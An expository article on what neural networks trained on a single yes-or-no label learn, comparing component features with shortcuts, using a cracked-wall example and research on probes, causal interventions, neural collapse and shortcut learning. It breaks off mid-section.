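# What a network trained on a yes-or-no label learns: the underlying features or a shortcut

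## What does it mean for a network to learn the features behind a yes-or-no label?

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to a category. The simplest kind answers a single yes-or-no question. The right answer often depends on simpler facts. For example, a surveyor may condemn a wall because it is cracked and holds up the floor above. Suppose an engineer trains a network only on thousands of photographs of walls and the surveyor's verdicts, and the network then gives the right verdict on new photographs. It might have learned one internal feature that tracks cracks and another that tracks load-bearing walls. It might instead rely on a property that happens to go with the verdict, or reach the verdict in a way no surveyor would recognise. The verdicts alone are often not enough to tell which of these happened, and much of the research on this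 question is about finding tests that can.

### Layers, activations and probes

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the numbers a hidden layer produces for a given input are its activations. In training, the network processes an example, a loss function measures how far the output is from the correct label, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. After many repetitions, the outputs mostly match the labels. The loss doesn't measure how the hidden layers produced those outputs. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) observes that the loss directly requires only the last layer to make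 the classes separable by a linear classifier, so any such separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

Alain and Bengio measured that by-product with what they called a linear probe. An investigator freezes the network, records the activations *h* of one layer for many inputs, and trains a small separate classifier to predict some property from them. For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes *w·h + b*, with *w* and *b* fitted to examples, and predicts "yes" when the result is above zero. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without affecting what they measure. Their own probes predicted the same classes as the network, but they pointed out that an investigator can train a probe on any other factor to test whether a layer holds information about it.

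Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace probing to neuroscience research on brain activity in the 2000s. Several groups applied the method to artificial networks around 2016. The paper also explains why a probe should not be too powerful. A flexible enough classifier could identify objects from activity in the retina, but that would not show that the retina recognises objects.

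### A wall, a crack and a chalk cross

Let A stand for "the wall is cracked" and B for "the wall is load-bearing". These are the component features, the simpler facts that determine the label. The label rule is the function that computes the label from them. Here the rule is A AND B, so a wall is unsafe if it is both cracked and load-bearing. Suppose each feature holds for half the walls, independently of the other, so that a quarter of the walls are unsafe.

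(Research on the insides of networks also uses "feature" in another sense. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it as a geometric structure in the activations that goes with a concept and affects what the model does. A component feature is a fact about the wall, whether or not any network tracks it.)

Surveyors also chalk a cross on the walls they condemn, before the photographer arrives. The cross, S, is a shortcut, meaning a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the label rule. Three yes-or-no properties allow eight kinds of photograph, but only four occur in training if the surveyors mark every condemned wall and no others.

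| Cracked (A) | Load-bearing (B) | Chalk cross (S) | In the training data? | Correct label (A AND B) | Output of a network that reads only S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | safe | safe |
| yes | no | no | yes | safe | safe |
| no | yes | no | yes | safe | safe |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | unsafe | unsafe |
| no | no | yes | no | safe | unsafe |
| yes | no | yes | no | safe | unsafe |
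| no | yes | yes | no | safe | unsafe |
| yes | yes | no | no | unsafe | safe |

The last two columns are identical in the top four rows. A fresh set of photographs collected in the same way will contain only those four kinds, so however large the set is, a network that computes A AND B and a network that detects chalk will both score 100%. If the surveyors sometimes forget, so that S agrees with the label in a share 1 − ε of cases, the two accuracies differ by only ε. With 98% agreement, the network that detects chalk scores 98%, but a network that computes A AND B and misclassifies an occasional blurry photograph might score 98% too.

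The test that works uses the bottom four rows, the conflict inputs, where S and the label rule disagree. On these inputs, a network that follows the rule gets everything right, and one that relies on S gets everything wrong. The tester can create conflict inputs by erasing the cross from an unsafe wall, or chalking one on a sound wall, and photographing the result.

Looking at the four conflict rows separately is useful because the training data doesn't determine the network's answer on any of them. This means 2⁴ = 16 yes-or-no functions of A, B and S fit the training data perfectly, including A AND B, S, and fourteen others. A network might compute A AND S, for instance, and label walls unsafe when they have both a crack and a cross. It would get two of the four conflict rows right, and its 50% average would look like guessing. The separate results would show that it is wrong about the cracked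 wall that has a cross but bears no load, and about the unsafe wall without a cross.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of a network that took a shortcut. The researchers trained a standard three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers controlled for position, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. In *Shortcuts*, an article for the magazine The Gradient, the researchers add that position and shape were equally valid solutions under the training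 set-up, so there was no reason to expect the network to use shape.

The position rule is complicated to put into words because neither "top" nor "right" predicts the label by itself; only the combination does. But a network that takes in raw pixels can apply the rule easily, with positive weights on the pixels in two corners and negative weights on those in the other two. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

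### More than two ways to be right

A network that answers correctly on its training data may be in any of four conditions, not just the two that "features or shortcut" suggests. Testing it with conflict inputs alone cannot distinguish all four.

The network may compute A and B and combine them. In that case, one part of its activations tracks whether the wall is cracked, another part tracks whether it bears load, and later layers combine the two. Suppose the wall is cracked and load-bearing, and we replace the part of the activations that tracks A with what it would be for an uncracked wall. The output should change from "unsafe" to "safe". If we do the same for a cracked wall that bears no load, the output should remain "safe". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) builds a general definition on this idea. Roughly, a network implements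 a computation if there is a suitable mapping from the network's states to the computation's variables, under which interventions have matching effects on both.

At least one network trained on a yes-or-no label seems to meet that standard. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a three-layer network trained on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the label is True if both pairs match or if neither does. The component features are "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches". Geiger and colleagues report that the trained network computes these two features and then checks whether they have the same value. They could not find this structure in single neurons or groups of neurons, and found it only after rotating the axes of a hidden layer.

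The network may read S. Nothing more is needed to explain its success on the training data, and the conflict inputs will expose it.

The network may also reach the label without using the shortcut or working out the two component features as separate steps. For A AND B, it could add evidence of cracking and evidence of load-bearing into a single number and answer "unsafe" when that number is high enough. It would then get every row of the table right, including the conflict rows. But you couldn't tell a cracked partition from a sound load-bearing wall by that number, because each meets only one of the two conditions.

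Geiger and colleagues describe a subtler case with two circuits for hierarchical equality. The first circuit checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the results. The second also checks the left pair, but computes the final answer directly from all four objects and copies it to the output. The two circuits agree on every possible input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. An intervention can, because flipping the value for the left pair flips the answer in the first circuit but not in the second. However, as Geiger and colleagues discuss at length, the second circuit also counts as an implementation of the first if the analyst may redescribe a system freely enough. How much freedom to allow is an open question, and Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a computation of the analyst's choosing.

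A network can also classify a new wall by its overall similarity to walls it remembers from training. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) tests for this with a method borrowed from cognitive psychology. Green objects are "dax" and purple objects are "fep", whatever their shape. One learner trains on green diamonds and purple diamonds, then has to classify a green circle. Only colour separates the two labels in its training data, so it will answer "dax" whether it follows a rule or goes by similarity. A second learner trains on the same objects plus purple circles. These make no difference if it follows the colour rule, but if it goes by similarity its accuracy drops, because the green circle now resembles a dax in colour and a fep in shape.

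Dasgupta and colleagues measure the size of that drop. In a simple two-dimensional version, a linear model showed no drop and a similarity-based model showed a large one. Neural networks fell in between, and the larger ones behaved more like the similarity-based model. The same design could be used for walls. We could train a network on every kind of brick wall but only on safe concrete walls, then test it on a concrete wall that is cracked and load-bearing.

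Lastly, the network may encode A and B but not use them. A probe can find cracks and load-bearing walls in the activations, while the network computes its output from the chalk cross or by some other route. This can happen because a crack is already present in the pixels, and a layer may pass it along without any later layer using it. Alain and Bengio found that even the random, untrained layers of a network for handwritten digits made the digits easier for a probe to classify, cutting the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

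Two studies from September 2026 found that the parts of a language model that encode a property can differ from the parts that use it, though language models learn from far more than one yes-or-no label. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements and split the model's activations into many small components. Removing components that mattered to the probe but not especially to the model's output flipped about 6% of the model's answers, compared with up to 27% for components that mattered to both and 1% for random ones. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a model represents its conversation partner's expertise. A probe detected expertise best at layer 8, where changing the representation had no effect on the output. Changes began to affect the output only near layer 36. That result comes from one model and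 28 base conversations.

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for a network to represent a property: its activations carry information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. A network that encodes cracks without using them meets only the first criterion, so by this standard it does not represent cracks. The third criterion helps explain mistakes. If a shadow puts the network into the state that cracks normally produce, and the network then condemns a sound load-bearing wall, we can explain the error by saying that the network misrepresented the shadow as a crack.

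Each pair of outcomes calls for its own test:

| Outcomes to tell apart | Test | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Computes A and B, or reads S | Conflict inputs | Whether the output follows the label rule or the cross |
| Computes A and B, or takes another route | Alter A or B inside the network; for similarity to examples, test combinations withheld from training | Whether the output changes as A AND B predicts; whether accuracy holds on the new combinations |
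| Computes A and B, or encodes them unused | Alter A or B inside the network | Whether the output changes as A AND B predicts |
| Reads S, or takes another route | Add or remove the cross and nothing else | Whether the output changes |
| Reads S with no trace of A and B, or reads S with both encoded unused | Probe for A and for B | Whether each is decodable, since behaviour will be the same |
| Takes another route, or encodes A and B unused | Probe for A and for B | Whether both are decodable separately |

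The baseline for the probe tests should be 75% accuracy, because someone who knows only the label can guess A correctly for that share of these walls. For the tampering tests, we need some evidence that changing the activations altered only A.

A network can also mix features and shortcuts. The network that computes A AND S tracks cracks and uses them, but it relies on the chalk cross instead of the load-bearing test. Neither "yes" nor "no" would correctly answer whether it learned the features, so an investigator has to test A and B separately.

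## Does training on one label build component features or discard them?

During training, only the error on the label changes the weights, so we first need to know how much each component feature helps to predict the label on its own. For simple label rules we can calculate this exactly, and the answer varies a lot between rules.

### What AND and XOR labels reveal about their parts

Write +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", for the features and the label alike. Assume as before that each feature holds for half the walls, independently of the other. The label for A AND B is then

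y = (−1 + A + B + AB) / 2

For a cracked, load-bearing wall, this formula gives (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = +1, and for the other three kinds of wall it gives −1. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) points out that any function of two yes-or-no features is a weighted sum of a constant, the two features and their product, with only one possible choice of weights. The weight on A is the average of y × A over all walls, which measures how closely the label follows A.

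An XOR ("exclusive or") label is "yes" when exactly one of the two features holds. Its formula is y = −AB, so the weights on A and B are both zero.

| A | B | AND label | AND label × A | XOR label | XOR label × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | | | 1/2 | | 0 |

By this measure, the AND label has a correlation of 1/2 with each feature, and the XOR label has a correlation of 0. The Pearson coefficient for AND is 1/√3, or about 0.58, because it also adjusts for unsafe walls being in the minority. An inspector who looked only for cracks would get 75% of the AND labels right but only 50% of the XOR labels, the same as guessing.

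Each training step follows whatever change lowers the loss at that moment. Under AND, a hidden unit that responds slightly more to cracked walls predicts the label slightly better, so the first steps strengthen that response. Under XOR, a slight sensitivity to cracks alone brings no improvement. A unit helps only once it responds to both features together in a non-linear way, and early training does little to push units towards that. AND also gets harder with more features, because the correlation between each feature and the label falls to 1/4 with three features and 1/8 with four, while for XOR it stays at zero.

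A network may not represent a feature separately from the others, even if the feature is easy to find. It can get every AND label right from the sum of the evidence for A and B. The sum is also enough for XOR, since the label is "yes" exactly when A + B = 0. So neither label requires the network to represent A and B separately. Whether it does so anyway depends on the inputs, the network's design and how it is initialized.

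### Four clusters and one label

Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi studied this in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (2024), using a task small enough to analyse unit by unit. They picked four random points as cluster centres and scattered training inputs around each. Clusters 1 and 2 had one label, and clusters 3 and 4 had the other. The network had a single hidden layer. To simplify the analysis, they froze the output weights at +1 or −1 and trained only the weights into the hidden layer, after checking that trainable output weights gave essentially the same results.

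Four clusters split into two pairs in three ways. The network trains on one split, and the other two are untrained groupings. Because the centres are random, we can name the clusters as we like. Say that cluster 1 holds walls with both features, cluster 2 walls with neither, and clusters 3 and 4 walls with just one. The label is then XOR, and the two untrained groupings are "cracked or not" and "load-bearing or not". So if a probe can still read the untrained groupings after training, A and B have survived training on a label computed from them. (This XOR is an easy one, because the four kinds of wall look entirely unlike one another and every split is equally easy to read from the input. An AND label would set one cluster against three, and Alleman and colleagues used only balanced labels.)

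The result depended on the activation function, the non-linear function that each hidden unit applies. The networks used either ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, or tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and +1. In both kinds of network, a linear classifier read the trained label more accurately as training went on. It also read the untrained groupings well in both, but its accuracy on them rose during training in ReLU networks and fell in tanh networks.

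The explanation lies in the rule by which one hidden unit's incoming weights *w* change at each step:

Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ, with εᵢ = wₒ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ − ŷᵢ is the network's error on it, wₒ is the unit's output weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function at the unit's current input. Each training input thus moves the weights towards or away from itself, by an amount that depends on the slope.

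The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so only inputs that switch the unit on change its weights. Suppose a unit's output should be high for clusters 1 and 2, but its random starting weights switch it on only for cluster 1. Training then moves the weights towards cluster 1, and the unit responds to that cluster even more strongly. Another unit specialises in cluster 2 in the same way. The two units contribute equally to the label, but together they separate the clusters better than the untrained layer did.

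Tanh is steepest near zero and almost flat where the unit already responds strongly. If the same unit starts with a strong response to cluster 1, that cluster hardly changes its weights, while cluster 2 still changes them a lot, so the two responses even out. Over time, all the units align with what Alleman and colleagues call the inter-class axis, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, and differences between clusters with the same label fade.

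To check this account, they clipped the ReLU function at 1 so that it flattened at both ends. Networks with the clipped function behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU sideways, so that it was linear around zero but still flat at only one end, had a modest effect.

The researchers also varied the positions of the clusters, using a number δ. At δ = 1 the centres are equally far apart, as in the first experiment. At δ = 0 they sit on the corners of a square, with clusters 1 and 2 at opposite corners, so A and B are the two sides of the square and the label is the hard version of XOR. The inter-class axis then vanishes because x₁ + x₂ equals x₃ + x₄, which is equivalent to the zero correlation in the table. Units in both kinds of network therefore lined up with the square's diagonals instead, A + B and A − B. Adding the diagonals gives 2A and subtracting them gives 2B, so the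 hidden layer kept both features even though this label gives the least help in finding them.

As δ increased past a small threshold, tanh networks largely discarded the arrangement of the inputs and kept the label. ReLU networks shifted gradually and kept strong traces of the input arrangement at every value of δ. When noise in the training inputs passed a certain level, tanh networks switched abruptly back to preserving the input arrangement. That level was higher when the two labels were easier to separate. Noise changed ReLU networks much less, though a modest amount made them reflect the label somewhat more.

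The contrast between the two functions also appeared in tasks with up to 32 clusters, in networks with five and ten hidden layers, and in image classifiers, though its size varied. In the deep networks, later layers resembled the label more and the input less than earlier layers did, so a probe's score will depend on which layer is probed. Yang, Saxe and Latham reach a similar conclusion by theory, showing that in very wide networks, learned representations depend more on the inputs and less on the targets with ReLU than with an S-shaped function. But their exact solutions assume that each term of the label formula has its own perpendicular direction in the output, while a single AND output has only one direction for all the terms.

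### Rich and lazy training

The size of the starting weights also affects what the hidden layer learns. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) describes two regimes. In lazy training, the starting weights are large, the hidden layer stays close to its random starting state, and the network learns mostly by adjusting the weights that read from that layer. In rich training, the starting weights are small, learning is slower, and the hidden layer changes to suit the task. When they trained a small network on XOR, the hidden weights came to point at the four combinations of inputs under rich training, but pointed in arbitrary directions under lazy training.

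Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* that this two-way split is too coarse, because networks that all count as rich can go through different stages and reorganise their activations in different ways. The split is still useful here because the two regimes preserve component features for different reasons.

In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) trained networks on AND and XOR of two features that the networks first had to extract from the input. Each input gave the horizontal and vertical coordinates of two points, one on each of two circles. The component features were whether each point lay in the upper half of its circle, so the horizontal coordinates were irrelevant.

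They began with a purely linear network on the AND task, where they could solve for the whole course of training. The network learned exactly one direction, the sum of the two vertical coordinates, which is again the combined evidence.

For networks with tanh units, Brandon and colleagues measured how much the activations changed when one of the points moved slightly. The hidden layer's activations changed most near the boundaries of the two component features, and the output changed most where the label changed. They conclude that the network first turns each continuous input into something close to a yes-or-no value and then applies the logic. In the XOR task, a network with two hidden layers did these steps one after the other, while a network with one hidden layer did both at once and performed about as well.

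For AND, this pattern shows that both features affect the hidden layer, but not that the layer represents them separately. A layer that held only the sum of the two vertical coordinates would produce the same pattern, because that sum also changes fastest near both feature boundaries, as the formula for the linear network confirms.

Next they left a block of inputs out of the XOR training data and compared rich and lazy networks with 100 hidden units. Only the rich networks gave correct answers on the missing block. Their input weights dropped the horizontal coordinates and kept the vertical ones. The lazy networks passed on a random mixture of all their inputs. A probe could well find A and B in a lazy network, as it could in an untrained one, but only because the network had discarded none of the input information.

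### Neural collapse

These experiments mostly concern small networks. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described a late stage of training in large image classifiers that seems to rule out component features, and named it neural collapse. When training continues after a network reaches zero error on its training data, the last-layer activations for all inputs with the same label converge towards a single point.

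If this happened completely in the AND network, every safe wall would produce the same last-layer activations, whether it was a cracked partition or a sound load-bearing wall. A probe for cracks could then be at most 75% accurate, which is the accuracy it could get from the label alone. For XOR the limit would be 50%.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, give the usual measure of this first property of neural collapse, known as NC1:

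NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

C is the number of labels. Σ_W describes how the activations spread around the average for their own label, and Σ_B describes how those averages spread around the overall average. The dagger marks a kind of matrix inverse, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the result. NC1 is roughly the spread within labels divided by the spread between them, and it falls towards zero as collapse proceeds.

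With a single yes-or-no label, NC1 measures spread only along the line joining the two labels' averages. When the two labels have equal numbers of examples, the formula reduces to 2s²/D², where D is the distance between the averages and s² is the spread within a label along that line. NC1 could therefore be zero even if the activations for cracked and sound walls with the same label were far apart, provided they differed only at right angles to the line. The stricter definition in *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) rules this out by requiring every activation to equal the average for its label, but according to the same paper, standard training does not enforce neural collapse in practice.

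*BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports that, in a model of living things, variation within a species survived long training in directions perpendicular to the differences between species. That model learned from 952,000 classes and their taxonomic names as text, which is very different from training on one yes-or-no label.

The theory behind complete collapse is also open to doubt, because most proofs treat the last-layer activations as numbers that training can set freely for each example. A real network has to compute them from the input with weights that all examples share, so Yang, Steinhardt and Hu suspected that the activations would still reflect the structure of the inputs.

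They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs to make five labels, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label, and called the result Coarse CIFAR-10. They then trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on it until the network made no errors on the training data. NC1 fell as expected, and the activations formed five clusters.

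Within each cluster, though, the two original classes remained distinct, with photographs from the same class lying closer together than photographs that shared only a label. The ten original groups had appeared early in training, before training on the five labels brought them together. The separation within each cluster was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

To see how much information was left, the researchers split each of the five clusters in two with an automatic grouping method that did not use the original labels. They trained a linear probe on the ten groups and tested it on new photographs, matching groups to original classes in whichever way scored best. The probe identified the original class over 93% of the time, about as well as a network trained on all ten classes. Someone who knew only the correct coarse label would guess the original class correctly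 half the time.

A five-way label, however, carries more information than a yes-or-no answer, and a network that must tell the aeroplane-and-dog pair from four other pairs may also learn to tell aeroplanes from dogs. The paper's appendices cover other learning rates, random mergers, a 100-class data set and other networks, but they include no image experiment with fewer than five labels. An experiment on artificial data merges eight clusters in pairs, leaving four labels.

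Their closest result to the one-label case is a theorem about a network with one hidden layer, four clusters and two labels. In the hidden layer, inputs from the same cluster end up much closer together than inputs from different clusters with the same label. But the proof covers only a limited number of training steps, while the units' responses are still small, so it doesn't establish what happens after the long training that produces neural collapse.

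The image result has exceptions too. VGG, an older network design, showed only the collapse and did not separate the original classes even early in training. The researchers could not explain why. Similarity between classes also mattered. When they trained ResNet-18 on 20 natural categories of five classes each, bicycles mixed with motorcycles and crabs mixed with lobsters, while buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed separate from the bicycles and motorcycles. The same classes were much better separated when they were grouped at random.

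### Weak features and readable features

A proof published a year later seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) analyse a network trained on one yes-or-no label, such as "cat or dog", where each answer covers *k* subclasses, such as breeds. They treat an image as a collection of patches. Some patches show a feature common to the whole class, such as the shape of a cat's ears, others show a feature found in only one subclass, and the rest are noise.

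The argument is based on how often each feature appears. The common feature appears in every ordinary training image of its class, but a given subclass feature appears in only about one in *k*, so the units that detect the common feature grow about *k* times faster. Once they are strong enough to predict the label, the error is close to zero and little remains to drive further learning. By the end of training, the response to the common feature is of order log *d*, where *d* is the size of a patch, and the response to a subclass feature is at most of order (log *d*)/*k*. With many subclasses, the response to each subclass feature is negligible, and Hong and colleagues conclude that the network can hardly detect these features. It then often misclassifies images in which the common feature is missing, a problem that training on the subclass labels removes.

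These two results are compatible, partly because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues measure the strength of a response, while Yang, Steinhardt and Hu measure whether a classifier can separate the groups. Suppose a network's response to the common feature is 10 and its response to a subclass feature is 1. If the second response varies at random by only 0.1, a probe can read it almost perfectly, because a probe can give a weak signal a large weight. The network's output, which adds the two responses, will still depend mostly on the first. The theorem limits the strength of the response but doesn't establish whether a probe could read it.

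The data differ as well. The proof requires many subclasses, while each label in Coarse CIFAR-10 has two. It also assumes that the subclasses share a feature that is sufficient for the label. Aeroplanes and dogs share no such feature, so the network has to recognise both to get the label right. The 20 natural categories, with five related classes each, fall in between. On these, the network separated some classes and blurred others, much as the two results together would suggest.

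What the wall network learns therefore depends largely on whether anything in the photographs can replace the component features. If nothing can, the network needs information about both cracks and whether the wall is load-bearing, although it may combine the two early and keep only the total. If every condemned wall has a chalk cross, the cross can serve as the common feature, and the result depends on how the cues compete.

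### Training on many labels at once

The evidence for separate features is much stronger when a network has to answer several questions about the same input. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a theorem for the case where each input is a noisy view of a hidden point with *D* coordinates, and each label gives the side of a particular straight boundary the point is on. If there are at least *D* labels, and their boundaries face in sufficiently different directions, a network that gives the correct probability for every label must encode an estimate of the whole hidden point. With the usual S-shaped output function, a linear probe can read the coordinates, and with many more labels than coordinates, the coordinates' directions in the activations become perpendicular.

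The proof works like finding a position on a map from several distances. When the input is noisy, the correct probability for a label depends on how far the point lies from that label's boundary. It is close to 50% near the boundary and close to 0 or 100% far away. Each output therefore gives one distance, and *D* suitable distances fix the point. Without noise, every output would be 0 or 1, and the distances could not be recovered.

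One label gives one distance, which for two coordinates leaves a line of possible points. Similarly, even a perfectly calibrated output for an AND label doesn't determine the probabilities of the two features. If a blurry photograph leaves the network unsure about both features, and the two uncertainties are independent, the correct probability of "unsafe" is the probability of a crack times the probability that the wall bears load. A result of 36% could come from 90% and 40% or from 60% and 60%.

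Vafidis and colleagues tested the theorem on recurrent networks, which process a sequence of inputs step by step. When there were two hidden coordinates, they trained a linear probe on three quarters of the possible positions and tested it on the remaining quarter. The probe accounted for 96% of the variation in the coordinates at those untrained positions (the median over five networks), nearly the 97% it reached when the training data covered all positions. Results were poor when there were fewer labels than coordinates. Transformers, the design behind most language models, did nearly perfectly once there were as many labels as coordinates. More noise in training also helped, and with enough of it, networks trained on three labels matched others trained on twelve.

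Multiple labels also favour separate features in two other theoretical studies. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) shows that separated features are an optimal solution when several yes-or-no tasks depend on the same underlying variables. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) proves that networks can recover categorical features exactly if they contain groups of units in which only the most active unit stays on. The theory requires at least as many tasks as there are categories across all features (four for two yes-or-no features), though fewer were enough in simulations.

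Extra labels help only if they follow real differences between the inputs. Hong and colleagues trained networks on wildlife photographs with finer and finer labels, then retrained them to recognise 11 broad groups. Biological subgroups reduced the error when there were fewer than about 1,000 of them. Randomly assigned subgroups gave the worst results of the labelling schemes they tried.

Even training on a label for each feature doesn't guarantee a separate unit for each one. Alleman and colleagues repeated their four-cluster experiment with two outputs, which in the wall example would be "cracked" and "load-bearing". Units in the tanh networks again followed the labels. In the ReLU networks, about half the units each responded mainly to a single cluster, like a unit that detects cracked partitions instead of cracks in general.

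## When a shortcut also predicts the label, which does the network learn?

In most of the experiments described so far, the network had only the component features to rely on. When the photographs again contain the chalk cross, the network can use either the features or the cross. It often learns to rely on the cross even when the cross matches the label only most of the time and using the features would be more accurate.

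### An easy feature against a more reliable one

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built a yes-or-no task in which a network could use an easy feature or a hard one to predict the label. Each input was a string of 32 bits. Sixteen of the bits carried the easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract, and the other sixteen carried the hard feature, an XOR of two bits. The hard feature matched the label on 90% of examples. They varied the easy feature's match from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, then measured its reliance on each feature using test inputs in which the other feature did not predict the label.

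When the easy feature predicted the label poorly, the network relied on the hard one. As the easy feature became a better predictor, the network switched to it too early. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more, even though the hard feature matched 90% of the time. At those rates, the two features disagree on about 26 of every 100 examples, and the hard feature is right on 18 of those 26.

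A probe on the last hidden layer could read the easy feature fairly well even when that feature did not predict the label. It could read the hard feature reliably only when the network used that feature. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer and 2,048 training examples, did only slightly better. Probes could still read single input bits from either half with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature in that half did not help predict the label.

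That last result matters for component features because the two bits behind the XOR are its components. Suppose a probe can read each bit with 80% accuracy and independent errors. Combining the two readings would give the correct XOR only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). So a network can contain a fair amount of information about the components but very little about the rule that combines them.

The network had only 256 examples, few enough that it could memorise the ones the easy feature gets wrong. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) ran a similar experiment with unlimited fresh examples, and there the network learned the better feature. Their core feature determined the label completely, and a simpler shortcut agreed with it in a fraction λ of cases. In one version, both features were parities, which extend XOR to more bits. The shortcut used 4 bits and the core feature used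 10. The shortcut delayed learning of the core feature, generally by more when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable. But even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

The size of the delay follows from a short calculation. Suppose the network has learned the shortcut and answers with the right degree of confidence. On the share λ of examples where the shortcut is right, the remaining error is 1 − λ. On the others it is λ. The average error left to drive further learning is therefore 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 1/2 for a network that has learned nothing, which gives a ratio of

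4λ(1 − λ)

When the shortcut agrees with the label on 90% of examples (λ = 0.9), the core feature gets 36% of its normal training signal. At λ = 0.99 it gets about 4%, and the signal shrinks toward zero as agreement approaches 100%. More data can make up for a weak signal, but it can't help if the shortcut always agrees with the label, because the core feature then gets no signal at all.

Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of hidden units learned the core feature and the shortcut. When λ was high, the shortcut's units kept their weights, and a probe could still detect the shortcut long after the network had learned the core feature. When λ was around 0.6, the shortcut faded.

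*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) varied the amount of training data directly. When the data contained two noisy parities, one of which matched the label on a fixed 85% of examples, both a plain fully connected network and a small transformer used the better feature once they had at least 80,000 training examples. A harder test put one perfect parity against five weak features, each matching the label on 60% of examples. With 8,000 examples, both networks reached about 99.9% accuracy on the training data, but they mostly failed to use the perfect feature when it covered ten bits or more. The five weak features can't account for accuracy that high, so the networks must have memorised much of the rest. With endless fresh examples, which rule out memorising, the plain network improved, while the transformer often did worse and sometimes learned nothing. More data therefore helps only if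 the network can find the better feature in the training time available.

The training algorithm also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, a popular variant that sets a separate step size for each weight. On data of the kind Qiu and colleagues designed, networks trained with Adam used the core feature more, while those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on the simple shortcut.

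### Two perfect cues

Hermann and Lampinen tested pairs of features that predict the label equally well, using images with seven possible labels instead of two. Each image showed a coloured, textured shape. In one training set each shape had its own colour, and in another each shape had its own texture, so either feature in the pair predicted the label perfectly.

The networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, learned one feature better than the other. After training on the first set, a probe could read colour from AlexNet almost perfectly and shape much less well. In two of the three layers tested, shape was harder to read than before training. When the two features were shape and texture, shape was easier to read, and texture fell below its untrained level in one layer. In ResNet-50, too, colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. Training can therefore partly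 erase a feature that predicts the label perfectly if another feature predicts it equally well.

The winners could have been predicted from how easily each feature could be read from an untrained network. Colour was the easiest of the three, followed by shape and then texture. The bit strings fit this pattern too. A probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with about 75% accuracy but could not read the hard one.

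Hermann and Lampinen also made one feature predict the label perfectly and let a second feature agree with the first only some of the time. Training generally left the second feature as easy to read from the network as before or made it harder to read, by about the same amount regardless of how often the features agreed. The second feature became slightly easier to read only when the agreement reached 90%.

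### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties that affect which feature a network learns. Predictivity is the share of examples on which a feature alone gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

To vary them independently, the researchers began each example with two hidden numbers, *z*ₛ for the shortcut and *z*𝒸 for the core feature, and spread them over an input of 100 numbers:

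x = αₛ zₛ wₛ + α𝒸 z𝒸 w𝒸

Here *w*ₛ and *w*𝒸 are random directions, and the α's are scales. Raising αₛ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without making it more informative.

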